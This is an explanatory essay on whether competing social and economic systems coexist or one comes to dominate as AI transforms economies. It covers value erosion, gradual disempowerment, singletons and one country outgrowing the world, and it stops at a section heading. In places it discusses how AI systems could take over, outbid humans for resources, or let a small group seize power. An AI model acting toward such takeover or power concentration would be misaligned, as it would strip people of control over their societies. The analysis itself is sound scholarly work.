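# Coexistence or dominance of rival social and economic systems under AI-driven competition

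## What competition between societies means and how it can end

A society's system is its set of rules about who owns artificial intelligence (AI), who directs it, and who receives what it produces. Several different systems now operate at once. Systems coexist if they last side by side and none conquers another, drains another of people and capital, or forces another to copy it. A system is dominant if it controls nearly all output or power, or if every other system has had to copy it. People who study advanced AI disagree about which outcome competition favours as machines take over more of the work that makes countries rich and strong.

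In July 2025 researchers met to discuss civilisation after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work humans do. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether cooperative strategies can survive against agents that replicate and consume resources as much as they can. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued that technological competition can push states to cut protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a game-theoretic argument that two competing states can, under certain conditions, reach an equilibrium that preserves welfare. Duvenaud, who convened the meeting, thought afterwards that nobody had yet described an especially plausible future that respects human interests.

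### How societies organise AI in late 2026

In the United States, private firms own and build the leading models, and the federal government steers them mainly through executive orders and voluntary pledges. eNCA's October news overview, *US, China, EU* (2026), describes the main measures. Under a June order, developers may voluntarily submit their strongest models for government inspection up to 30 days before release. In September, the heads of the major AI companies pledged independent audits and board-level oversight, but companies face no penalty for falling short. By October, Congress had passed no federal AI law but had also refused to override state laws.

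China has large private AI companies too, but the ruling Communist Party sets their direction. Guidance that its Central Committee and the State Council issued in October calls for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. *Divergent Paths* (China Money Network, 2026) notes that the same document also promotes the spread of AI through Chinese industry. According to *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026), many observers call China's regulation "vertical" because officials write separate rules for separate applications. They contrast it with the "horizontal" approach of the European Union, whose AI Act of 2024 covers many uses in one law.

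Competition has already altered Europe's system. European companies feared that the EU's AI Act would hold them back as they tried to catch up with American and Chinese rivals, and they won a delay to its rules on high-risk uses. eNCA reported that they have also been wary of calls to slow AI development, because a slowdown might lock in the American giants' lead.

None of these systems is pure, and people within the American one are debating its most basic rule, who owns companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public take a 50% stake in AI companies through a wealth fund. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reported in June that Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told Sanders he could not support that figure but wanted the public to hold equity. President Trump, whose administration had already acquired 10%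 of the chipmaker Intel, called the idea "very interesting". By July Altman was suggesting 5%, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). The idea remains a proposal for now, and *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism for such a stake existed when Trump took it up in June.

The number of systems depends on how finely one distinguishes them. The sociologist De Sousa Santos (2026) argues in *Between the USA-State Inc. and China's Party-State* that the United States and China lead two segments of one global capitalism. The American segment is built around corporations that the state serves, and the Chinese segment around a state that the party directs. On this view, much of the convergence has already happened. Someone who cares mostly about censorship or elections will still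 see two very different systems.

### What AI economies can differ in

Ownership of AI capital (the chips, data centres and robots, or shares in the firms that hold them) is probably the dimension that matters most in the long run. As long as most people live on wages, ownership mainly affects how unequal a society is. If capital comes to earn nearly all income, ownership and transfers will determine who has an income at all.

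Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, order the main ways governments could spread the gains by how much control over capital each gives citizens. A universal basic income gives them little, because the state sends cash and citizens influence firms only by voting for politicians who can tax and regulate business in their territory. A sovereign wealth fund gives somewhat more, because the state owns and votes shares and collects dividends wherever the firm operates. Alaska's fund pays its dividends out to residents, while Norway's pays for public services. Under universal basic capital, citizens hold the shares themselves. In Trammell and Ho's extreme case, each citizen receives some machinery and a switch that can shut it down, so that people could withhold capital much as strikers now withhold labour.

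The choice between transferring income and transferring capital also affects how a system fares against rivals. Cash payments depend on a tax base that can move abroad, whereas shareholders keep their stake in a firm if it relocates. The Noema magazine essay *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* describes redistributing income as treating symptoms, since a few people would still own the capital and might become powerful enough to escape taxation. The CSIS think-tank paper *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* raises a more immediate concern, that long unemployment among office workers would damage families' balance sheets as well as their incomes. These arguments against cash are not conclusive. Trammell and Ho point out that rich countries already make large transfers to people whose labour the market values little, above all the elderly, and that recipients of a basic income could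 use it to buy shares if they wished.

Finally, systems can differ in how much work they leave to humans. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) divide the transition into two stages. In the first, labour matters less, but humans still consume most of what the economy makes. In the second, autonomous AGI systems produce most economic value and also use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. How far labour's role shrinks depends partly on technology. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reasons that if some important goods still require human labour, demand for it will soar and its share of income could even rise. Once no goods require it, the share going to owners of machines approaches 100%. A society might still reserve teaching, judging or nursing for people by law, or refuse AI altogether. Its output would then presumably be lower than it could be, and whether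 it can keep to that choice depends on the pressure from its rivals.

### Four channels of competition

That pressure runs through four channels: coercion, differential growth, imitation, and the movement of people and capital.

Coercion includes conquest, threats, blockades and the denial of supplies. American export controls are a current example. eNCA quotes analysts at the Oxford China Policy Lab who report a perception in China that such measures have constrained its AI development for years.

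Differential growth can happen without hostility. If two societies leave each other alone but one keeps growing faster, it will eventually account for most of the world's output.

Imitation can be free or forced, and the two are hard to tell apart. A government may copy a rival's rules because it admires the results or because it fears falling behind, and the European delay seems to come more from fear. Third countries choose between rival approaches as customers. Mbachu (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions*, describes the United States' market-driven approach and China's open-source approach competing for adoption abroad. Copying is also often partial. China, for example, joined the world market but kept the Communist Party in command.

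People and capital can also move between societies, and which societies attract migrants is a separate empirical question from which attract investors. Capital moves more easily, because people care far more about where they live than about where their investments are. Trammell argues that full automation would make capital even more mobile, since a robot factory needs no skilled local workforce. Capital also shifts faster when returns are higher. Suppose an investor holds equal capital in two countries, and one raises its taxes, so all new investment goes to the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade. At a return of 100%, this would happen within a year.

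One channel of competition can feed another, as when the movement of capital produces growth and growth gives a country the means to coerce others. Tax havens stay small today because an economy's size depends on its population and technology, so larger countries can easily punish them. Trammell warns that if capital alone could make an economy large, the country that attracted the most might outgrow the rest of the world combined and then threaten anyone who tried to sanction it.

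### Four ways it can end

Competition between societies may leave several different systems in place, each with its own rules. It may lead to convergence, in which governments and borders survive but the rules become more alike because societies copy one another. It may also end in displacement, in which either a rival conquers a society, or the society's people and capital leave until little remains for its rules to govern.

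In the remaining possibility, which is easy to confuse with displacement, a system's share of world output shrinks towards nothing while its people grow richer every year. A community with a thousandth of world output may have better medicine and more leisure than it had when its share was a tenth. By the definitions above, the large system would be dominant, but the two would still coexist as long as it left the small one alone. The main risk is that it would not. A society with a very small share may be unable to defend itself or to bargain, so its survival would depend on the goodwill of others.

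### What selection requires

Arguments that competition will select one system borrow from evolutionary theory. Selection, in the broad sense that fits societies, is the process by which some variants become more common because they survive, grow, or attract members or imitators more than others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1970 list of what the biological process needs: individuals vary, the variants differ in survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in their contribution to later generations. For societies, the equivalents are variation, differential success and persistence, which takes the place of heredity. If countries redrew their economic rules at random every few years, no system would keep a growth advantage long enough to spread.

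Natural selection is an imperfect model of competition between societies, because societies seldom have offspring. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) describes a case he calls culling, in which nobody reproduces but the mix of two types changes because one resists disease less well and dies faster. He largely accepts that culling is only part of natural selection and not enough on its own, but it closely resembles competition between states that die or endure. Another of his cases resembles societies growing at different rates. Every individual splits into two, but type A does so every day and type B every second day, so A multiplies by 2 a day and B by the square root of 2, about 1.41. Both types leave the same number of offspring per individual, and B becomes rare only because it reproduces more slowly.

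Other differences between societies and organisms limit what one can infer. There are only about two hundred states, and a handful of them build the most advanced AI, so one war or lucky discovery can outweigh an advantage that would show up on average across thousands of cases. Societies also deliberately copy each other and reform themselves, whereas an organism cannot choose to adopt a rival's metabolism. American politicians, for example, debate public ownership of AI firms. Deliberate change does not rule out selection. Godfrey-Smith holds that selection can act on variation that is already directed towards what works, though it may then explain less of the result. The more governments foresee and correct problems, the more the outcome reflects their choices.

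### A model of two systems

The replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory, shows how quickly a steady advantage turns into dominance. Let two systems, A and B, make up the whole world, let x be A's share of output, and let fA and fB be their growth rates. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(fA − fB)

The left side is the rate at which A's share changes. The product x(1 − x) is small when either system is rare and largest when their shares are equal, so change starts slowly, speeds up and slows again. With a growth gap of 2 percentage points a year, A gains about 0.18 percentage points of share a year when it holds 10% and 0.5 when it holds half.

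The ratio of A's output to B's, x/(1 − x), grows exponentially at the rate fA − fB. For A's share to rise from 10% to 90%, the ratio must rise from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. The time this takes is the natural logarithm of 81, about 4.39, divided by fA − fB. A gap of 2 points gives roughly 220 years, longer than most constitutions have lasted, and a gap of 20 points gives roughly 22 years, about one generation.

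A society can lose most of its share of the world economy without being ruined. Suppose B grows at 1% a year and A at 3%. Over 220 years, B falls from 90% of the world economy to 10%, but its own output rises ninefold. If A instead grows at 21%, B's share falls just as far in 22 years, and its output rises by only about a quarter. B's people are better off in both cases, but in the second they have far less time to adapt to a much larger neighbour.

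Imitation can follow the same equation. If societies meet at random and the worse performer copies the better with a probability proportional to the gap in their performance, then the fraction x of societies that use system A changes at a rate proportional to x(1 − x)(fA − fB), even though no society has outgrown another or disappeared.

Much depends on whether the gap in growth rates stays fixed, as the equation assumes. The gap would narrow if the slower system borrowed the faster one's techniques, and it could widen if growth were superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate rises over time. The equation also leaves out sudden conquest and the invention of a third system. Finally, it doesn't allow a type to return once its share reaches zero, although a real society can revive rules it knows only from books.

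The gap may also depend on the shares. In frequency-dependent selection, a variant's advantage changes as it becomes more common, which can allow several variants to persist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the simplest case, in which each type spreads when it is the rarer one and the mixture settles at a point where both persist. Darwin gave a similar explanation for why some plant species keep two forms of flower. The difference between the forms promotes crossing, so neither replaces the other. Trade might have the same effect among societies. If B were the main supplier of something A's industries needed, the price of that good could rise as B shrank, and B's growth would recover.

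To model this, replace the constant gap with s(x* − x), where x* is some share between 0 and 1 and s is a positive number:

dx/dt = s x(1 − x)(x* − x)

The right side is positive when x is below x*, so A's share rises, and negative when x is above x*, so the share falls. The mixture at x* is therefore stable, and small disturbances shrink at the rate s x*(1 − x*). If x* = 0.6 and s = 0.1 a year, A outgrows B by 5 percentage points a year at a 10% share, grows equally fast at 60%, and lags by 3 points at 90%. Half of a small disturbance disappears in about 29 years. Neither system can drive the other out by growth alone, because whichever is nearly extinct grows faster.

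If the gap has the opposite sign, so that a system does better the more common it already is, x* becomes a tipping point. This could happen if shared standards or a larger pool of data favour the majority. With x* at 60%, a system that starts with 55% of the world shrinks towards nothing, but if it starts with 65% it takes over nearly everything, even if each system's rules are the same in both cases.

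## The view that competition wears away human welfare

In the two-system model above, the difference in growth rates is an assumption. People who expect competition to wear away human welfare have a general explanation for such differences. Every society divides its resources between things its members value for their own sake and things that help it grow or win. Leisure, care for the sick and restraints on the police all use resources, and a rival that does without them can put more into expansion.

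The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where beings that spend on what they enjoy lose to beings that spend only on success. Suppose two societies have the same technology, earn the same return r on their capital, and don't attack each other. One reinvests its whole return, while the other spends a fraction c of it on enjoyment. They grow at r and (1 − c)r, so their growth rates differ by cr. If r is 5% a year and c is 40%, the difference is 2 percentage points, as in the slower example above. If AI raised r to 50%, the difference would be 20 points, and the society that reinvests everything would take over in about a generation instead of two centuries.

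Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) popularized a related idea. In Alexander's examples, each competitor can gain an edge by giving up something that all of them value. Once one does, the rest have to follow. They end up in the same relative positions as before, but without the thing they valued.

This kind of loss is usually called value erosion. People lose things they care about because those who give them up compete better. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, credits the term to the political scientist Allan Dafoe and treats it as part of a broader idea, the "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, and it counts as value erosion only if it falls far short of what was possible.

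Assadi describes two ways this could happen. Technology might eventually stop advancing, and whichever practices were most competitive at that point could stay dominant indefinitely. Or competition might change what the competitors want. Software minds that can copy and edit themselves might evolve to concentrate better, enjoy their work more, or be more afraid of doing it badly, and they might lose traits that no longer helped, as whales lost their feet. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they stop being conscious because consciousness brings no economic advantage. Ending the competition later would not undo such changes, because whoever then chose the future would already have the altered values.

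### Competition between states

Dafoe applied the argument to whole societies in a 2015 article on technological determinism, the idea that technology shapes society more than people's choices do. Many historians and sociologists of technology reject that idea. When they study how people developed the bicycle or the aeroplane, they find rival visions, dead ends and no predetermined outcome. Dafoe accepts that this can be true on a small scale, but argues that over centuries and across many societies, military and economic competition limits which choices can last.

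In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe described how competition pushes societies to adopt a technology. At first the technology only makes a new way of living possible, and any society can ignore it. Once one society uses it to gain an advantage, the others must either adopt it too or lose resources to that society. Critics of determinism have said that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

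Competition can overrule a society's choice, as it did in Japan. The country's rulers had deliberately limited its technology for centuries when Commodore Perry brought American steam warships into Tokyo Bay in 1853. The United States forced Japan to open to trade, and within 15 years the Meiji Restoration was under way and the country was rushing to catch up. But the people don't necessarily end up worse off. The Japanese today are far richer than their ancestors were under isolation.

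The rise of farming is a better case for the pessimists. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Assadi writes that over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they displaced. Dafoe thinks the health and welfare of the median person probably declined between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Assadi presents the competitive explanation of farming's spread as plausible but not established. If it is right, competition led nearly all of humanity to adopt a way of life that made most people worse off, without anyone choosing that outcome.

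More recent evidence supports one part of this mechanism, Dafoe's claim that rivalry drives adoption. Researchers examined two centuries of technology adoption and found that countries take up new technologies faster when power is less concentrated in the international system, and that governments promote adoption partly out of concern about rising competition. The findings do not show whether the technologies that rivalry favours are bad for the people who live with them.

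Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe argue in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024) that a seemingly beneficial technology can lower well-being by making inegalitarian states more competitive. The anarchy of the title is the absence of any government above states. An example with invented numbers shows how such a technology could lower well-being.

| | Strength before | Strength after | Well-being before | Well-being after |
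|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian states | 100 | 110 | 10 | 11 |
| Inegalitarian states | 90 | 130 | 6 | 6.6 |

Before the technology arrives, egalitarian states are stronger, so most people live in them and well-being averages close to 10. The technology then raises well-being by a tenth in both types of state, so everyone is better off at first. But the inegalitarian states are now stronger, and over time they conquer the egalitarian states or are copied by them. Average well-being ends up near 6.6. A government could not avoid this by refusing the technology, because its state would be even weaker without it.

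This can happen only if the technology strengthens unequal states more than equal ones and competition is severe enough to eliminate the weaker type. Whether the first condition holds depends on the technology. Mass armies may have favoured rulers who looked after their subjects, whereas oil may have freed rulers from needing their subjects. Patell challenges the second condition in the reply about two competing states.

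A society can also erode its own standards before any rival defeats it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a race in which the countries most willing to take shortcuts on safety pull ahead, and more conscientious countries lower their standards to keep up. The EU's delay of its rules on high-risk AI looks like a mild example. The same essay acknowledges that competition without coercion has been a major force for progress, because it lowers prices and favours ideas that are true or useful. Pessimists therefore need a reason to think AI will change which kind of competition prevails.

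### Pressures inside each society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because all three have needed people to function. In the United States, workers' pay is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending is around 70%, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. People also have some deliberate control through voting, strikes and boycotts. But Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of the dependence on human labour and thought is easy to underestimate, because no society has ever been without it. Even brutal regimes needed their populations, and tended to collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs.

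AI could remove that dependence without a sudden takeover or machines plotting against their owners. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose business to firms that let AI decide. Training a worker takes years, while a new copy of an AI system needs only the computing power to run it. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social contributions for humans and face few equivalent costs for machines. If people expect machines to do a job soon, fewer train for it and firms invest less in training them, which makes replacement more likely.

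Kulveit and colleagues doubt that state action would be enough to protect citizens' economic position in a democracy, because losses in one area spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and favourable policy then makes them richer. A state that relies on taxes from AI firms has less reason to listen to its citizens, and if AI also gives that state more influence over culture, citizens will find it harder to organise.

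The strength of the links between economic and political influence determines whether people are disempowered or only lose some influence. Suppose people lose a units of political influence for each unit of economic influence they lose, and b more units of economic influence for each unit of political influence they lose. An initial economic loss of 1 then grows to 1/(1 − ab) if ab is less than 1. If a and b are both 0.5, the total loss is only 1.33. If both are 0.9, it is above 5, and once ab reaches 1 the loss has no limit within the model. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that both links exist, but a and b would be very hard to measure.

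Institutions could weaken the links. For example, rules on campaign spending or media ownership make it harder to turn money into policy. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that writing about the long-run future of AI pays too little attention to how institutions steer societies towards or away from disaster. This seems a fair criticism of any account in which the feedback continues unchecked. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that the institutions are also under pressure, and that a country that holds back will lose to countries that do not.

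They distinguish a mild outcome from a severe one. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever through dividends or transfers while their share of economic influence tends towards zero. Humanity within every society then resembles the shrinking but prosperous community described earlier. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials or because nobody maintains the supply chains that humans rely on. The mild outcome becomes the severe one only if people lose their income or the laws that protect it.

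### Wasteful races and built-in advantages

In a talk at the 2025 workshop, and a longer version in San Francisco that month, Carlsmith separated several worries that the pessimistic literature tends to treat as one. Carlsmith thinks human workers will eventually be uncompetitive at nearly everything, but denies that this settles whether human aims will lose out. A guard hired to protect children is working for the parents' aim, and highly competitive AI systems might likewise work for human aims. Carlsmith asks whether those aims would still be at a disadvantage even if engineers knew how to make AI pursue them.

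One way competition can reduce human welfare is through a race that leaves every party worse off than some available alternative. Two states that fear each other build huge arsenals, although both would rather keep small ones and spend the savings elsewhere. Space colonisation could produce similar waste if each party spent extra resources to arrive first. These races are hard to stop, but nobody wants the waste for its own sake, so an agreement to limit the race could benefit them all.

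A rival may instead have a built-in advantage because of what it wants. Carlsmith's example is an actor with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If burning up a galaxy would let a civilisation reach the next one 1% faster, a civilisation that wanted to use the galaxy for something, even making paperclips, would sign a treaty against burning it. The locust would refuse, since burning and moving on is what it wants. Carlsmith criticises *Meditations on Moloch* for not separating these situations clearly enough, because better coordination helps with wasteful races but does little against a locust.

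No existing society is a locust in this sense. Governments that pursue growth or power nearly always want them partly for something else, even if only the comfort of the people in charge. Carlsmith is more concerned about a gradual shift. If valuing power slightly more for its own sake gives an actor a slight edge, selection can move the whole population of actors in that direction. China and the United States could bargain over many things, but that would not by itself stop this shift within their own firms, armies or AI systems.

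### Whether a good society can copy its rivals' methods

The main argument against built-in disadvantage is the strategy-stealing assumption, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano called it in 2019. It holds that actors with good aims can copy any competitor's methods and so suffer no inherent handicap. The name comes from game theory, where showing that a player could adopt the opponent's winning strategy sometimes proves that the player is not at a disadvantage. By this argument, a humane country can save, build and arm exactly as its ruthless rival does, and differ only in how it finally uses the proceeds.

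Carlsmith lists several ways in which this could fail. A good society might refuse to lie, cheat or steal. The winning method might also involve suffering or tyranny, so that copying it would destroy what the society was trying to protect. This seems the most serious failure for rival social systems, because a system's rules are much of what its members care about. A country that adopted a rival's secret police, for example, would be changing more than its methods. If MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe are right about some technologies, inegalitarian rule would be a winning method of this kind.

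A good society can also fail because it takes on burdens that a less scrupulous rival avoids. It has to keep fragile human beings alive. It has to work to ensure that its successors, human or artificial, still share its values, while a rival indifferent to what its successors want can skip this work. It may pause to consider whether a plan is cruel or reckless, and a rival that never asks will move sooner, even on a plan it would regret on reflection. Finally, some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.

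How much the cost of keeping people alive matters depends on whether it grows with the economy. The earlier calculation assumed that a society always spends the same fraction of its return on enjoyment, so that it falls further behind forever. Suppose instead that looking after its people costs a fixed amount F each year. If K is the society's capital, then

dK/dt = rK − F

If a rival starts with the same capital K₀ and spends nothing on people, the society's capital approaches a constant fraction of the rival's, 1 − F/(rK₀), as long as F is less than rK₀. With starting capital of 100 and a cost of 1 a year, that fraction is 80% at a return of 5% and 98% at a return of 50%. Faster growth reduces the society's disadvantage here, whereas in the earlier calculation it made the society lose its share sooner.

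So a rich society could perhaps protect its people's basic welfare while losing very little competitiveness. This would be harder if people expected their consumption to rise in step with output, as they generally have so far, or if they needed land or energy that AI systems also needed. The calculation also leaves out the moral constraints, which no amount of growth can offset.

A society might also postpone its own goals. Assadi mentions that groups with values that put them at a competitive disadvantage might compete hard until they are safe from attack, then turn to what they care about. This can work only if they eventually become safe and their values survive a long period of acting like their rivals.

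Carlsmith also doubts parts of the pessimistic case. Carlsmith admits that it is "a little cheat-sy" to search every conceivable value system for one that would beat yours, because the assumption then fails if any such system is possible, even if it never exists. Actual rivals may have scruples and vulnerable populations of their own. Liberal societies have done well for roughly a century, but Carlsmith regards this as a small sample of the political arrangements that could exist, so the historical record doesn't settle much either way.

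There may be no single ranking of systems by competitiveness. One society might win wars while another attracts the most talented migrants. If system A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no system is the most competitive, and the outcome depends on where and in what order they meet. This weakens any claim that competition must converge on one ruthless type, though every system in such a cycle could still treat people badly.

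Power and goodness may also be more closely connected than pessimists assume. Consciousness may come with any mind clever enough to model itself, and a fiercely competitive world would still need intelligence and some cooperation. Carlsmith takes these possibilities seriously but notes that cooperating for advantage gives nobody a reason to be kind to the weak. When an audience member pointed out that markets reward firms for giving people what they want, Carlsmith replied that markets respond to preferences in proportion to the money behind them, which would be little for people who have lost their income.

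### The danger in stopping the competition

If some rivals have a built-in advantage, the classic remedy is to prevent them from arising or growing strong. Assadi identifies three conditions that could each in principle stop competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban advantageous but undesirable practices, states could coordinate closely enough to ban them without one, or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its rivals. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands had something like this protection while farmers could not reach them by sea.

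Assadi turns this into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, assuming one is inevitable if all three conditions fail. The bound is the probability of no world government, times the probability of no strong coordination given no world government, times the probability of no strong defensive advantage given neither. Someone who puts these at 80%, 70% and 50% should accept a probability of at least 28%, leaving aside the chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first. Getting the bound below 1% would take about 80% confidence in each condition, given that the earlier ones had failed. The true probability could be higher than the bound, because a world government might fail to restrain competition.

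The obvious objection is that modern states seem to have plenty of freedom to make choices that don't help them compete. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks probably makes them less competitive, and constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without being obviously advantageous. Assadi suspects that this freedom may be temporary. People are now far richer than subsistence requires, which leaves a surplus to spend on other goals, and technology changes so quickly that no set of institutions has time to take over before conditions shift. If growth reached its physical limits and technology stopped changing, selection would have more time to act on poorer societies. This claim concerns the very long run, so it gives little guidance about the coming decades.

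Restraining competition could also go badly wrong. Whoever did it would need to recognise dangerous values early and have the power to suppress them, perhaps by forbidding the creation of certain AI systems or by capping growth, reproduction and military strength. Carlsmith compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The controllers might be tyrants, or they might be incompetent, like a monopoly that keeps out anyone who could do better. Even a well-meaning authority might lock in a mistake and end the experiments that would have revealed it. Assadi likewise warns that attempts to stop value erosion may fail or increase other risks. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of restraint, at least on locust-like values, but does not assume that a real attempt at restraint would turn out as its supporters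 intended.

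## The view that one country or bloc will outgrow the rest

An authority able to restrain competition everywhere would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency could take any form, including a democratic world government, a conquering state or a single AI in charge of everything. States might create a singleton by agreement, or one actor might create it alone if it gained what Bostrom in 2014 called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or resources large enough to allow complete world domination.

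A country with such an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to rule the world, though it is unclear whether it could have done so. A singleton could also contain several social systems, for example if a federal world government let its regions run their economies differently. Having many independent states would not guarantee different systems either, since two hundred of them could all copy the same rules.

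*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines an economic route to a decisive strategic advantage, which is less obvious than a military one. Tom Davidson wrote the essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argues that if the country leading in AI came to produce nearly all the world's output, it could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls the argument speculative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop that country.

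### How a lead can widen by itself

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes stay the same. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and it still would be after a century of equal growth.

Davidson argues that AGI could end this stability, because an economy could turn its output directly into more labour by building computers and robots. The extra labour would produce more output, which would pay for still more labour. Growth would become superexponential, and a simple equation for it is

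Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time in years and k is a positive constant. Differentiating gives dY/dt = kY², so the growth rate is kY, and an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries that neither trade nor learn from each other start with outputs of 2 and 1.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share |
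|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2% | 1% | 67% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 10% | 1.7% | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 100% | 2% | 98% |

If both countries had grown at the same fixed rate, the leader's share would have stayed at 67%. Under the equation, the follower nearly doubles its output, but the leader's economy becomes about fifty times as large. The leader's output would become infinite in year 50, which is impossible, so the equation can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth.

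In the two-system model from earlier, if x is the leader's share of output and Y is now the combined output of both countries, the gap between their growth rates is kY(2x − 1). The tipping point is therefore at 50%. A country with more than half of the output grows faster than its rival, and for any given share, the gap in growth rates widens as the world economy grows.

For one country to end up with nearly everything in this way, output would eventually have to double every couple of years. Davidson thinks that output might double in weeks at the limits of technology, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. If those economists are right, this mechanism will not widen a lead in output.

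### Trade and self-sufficiency

The equation treats each country as a closed economy, but countries that trade extensively behave more like one large economy. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow a bloc of all the others, and the United States has about a quarter. As an example, suppose American output starts at 1 and the rest of the world's at 3, with k still at 0.01. If the rest consists of six separate economies of 0.5 each, American output grows without limit as year 100 approaches, while each of the others only doubles. If the six trade as a single economy, their output grows without limit as year 33 approaches, while American output rises by only half.

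Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. A share of 25% cannot rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give the United States 73%. I would not give the comparison much weight, since Britain never came near to producing half the world's output, and other countries later built mills and railways of their own. A bloc would need a smaller rise, because the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

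But no country makes everything it needs to grow. Chip production depends on firms in many countries. Without ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines that trade stops suddenly and every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would keep that share and could go on to outgrow the rest. It might also use its position to negotiate a trade deal that preserved its lead, or withdraw from trade gradually.

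The delay caused by a loss of output depends on when the loss occurs. In the equation, an economy with output Y has 1/(kY) years left before its growth runs away. If a leader with an output of 2 loses two thirds of it, the wait lengthens from 50 years to 150. If it holds off until its output is 100, the same loss lengthens the wait from one year to three. Few governments would accept a century's delay for the sake of future dominance, but some might accept two years. This assumes that the loss falls equally on everyone. If a leader depended on foreign suppliers more than they depended on it, its share of total output could drop below half.

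### Whether rivals could copy the leader

Davidson takes technological diffusion to be the most serious objection. The leader has to discover new techniques, while followers can buy, imitate or steal them. This helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for long periods. In the extreme case where every discovery reached both countries at once, both would grow at the same rate, proportional to their combined output, and their shares of that output would never change.

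AI techniques already spread this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made the model easier to reproduce, since it included a graph relating performance to the computing power used while answering. When a company sells access to a model, customers can train their own models on its output. Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

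American companies would also have commercial reasons to spread the technology. If the United States had the best AI but most of the world's factories and workers were elsewhere, an American company could earn a great deal by having its AI direct German workers in German factories. Those workers might build robots that then build more robots. If several American companies competed for this business, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit. Whichever side kept the profit, much of the new industrial base would be outside the United States.

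To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales, which would lower national output for a while in return for a larger share of world output later. Excluding other democracies would also conflict with values that many Americans hold. Davidson sees two ways it might still happen. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy. Or the United States and its allies could extend their current controls on chip exports and keep AGI from authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China could do the same if China came out ahead.

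Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecasting scenario, replied to Davidson that a leader might not need such an effort. Leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If AI made progress in one country a hundred times faster, a rival that took six months to copy a product would have a product fifty years out of date at today's pace of progress. Secrets would also be easier to keep once AI systems did all the research, because no human employee would know enough to leak it and a foreign government could not place a human spy among the AI systems. Kokotajlo thought even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

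Davidson answered that followers would have AI as well, so copying should speed up along with invention, and that rivals probably learn more from products and publications than from spies. But Kokotajlo had been imagining a country with superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human, whose rivals had nothing comparable. Davidson agreed that in that case a six-month lead could leave followers too slow to copy, but thought they might recover if AI progress levelled off while the leader still needed years to build its factories and robots. The dispute is therefore largely about how long one country would have such AI to itself and how fast it could turn ideas into machines, which neither claimed to know.

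### Whether a winning bloc would hold together

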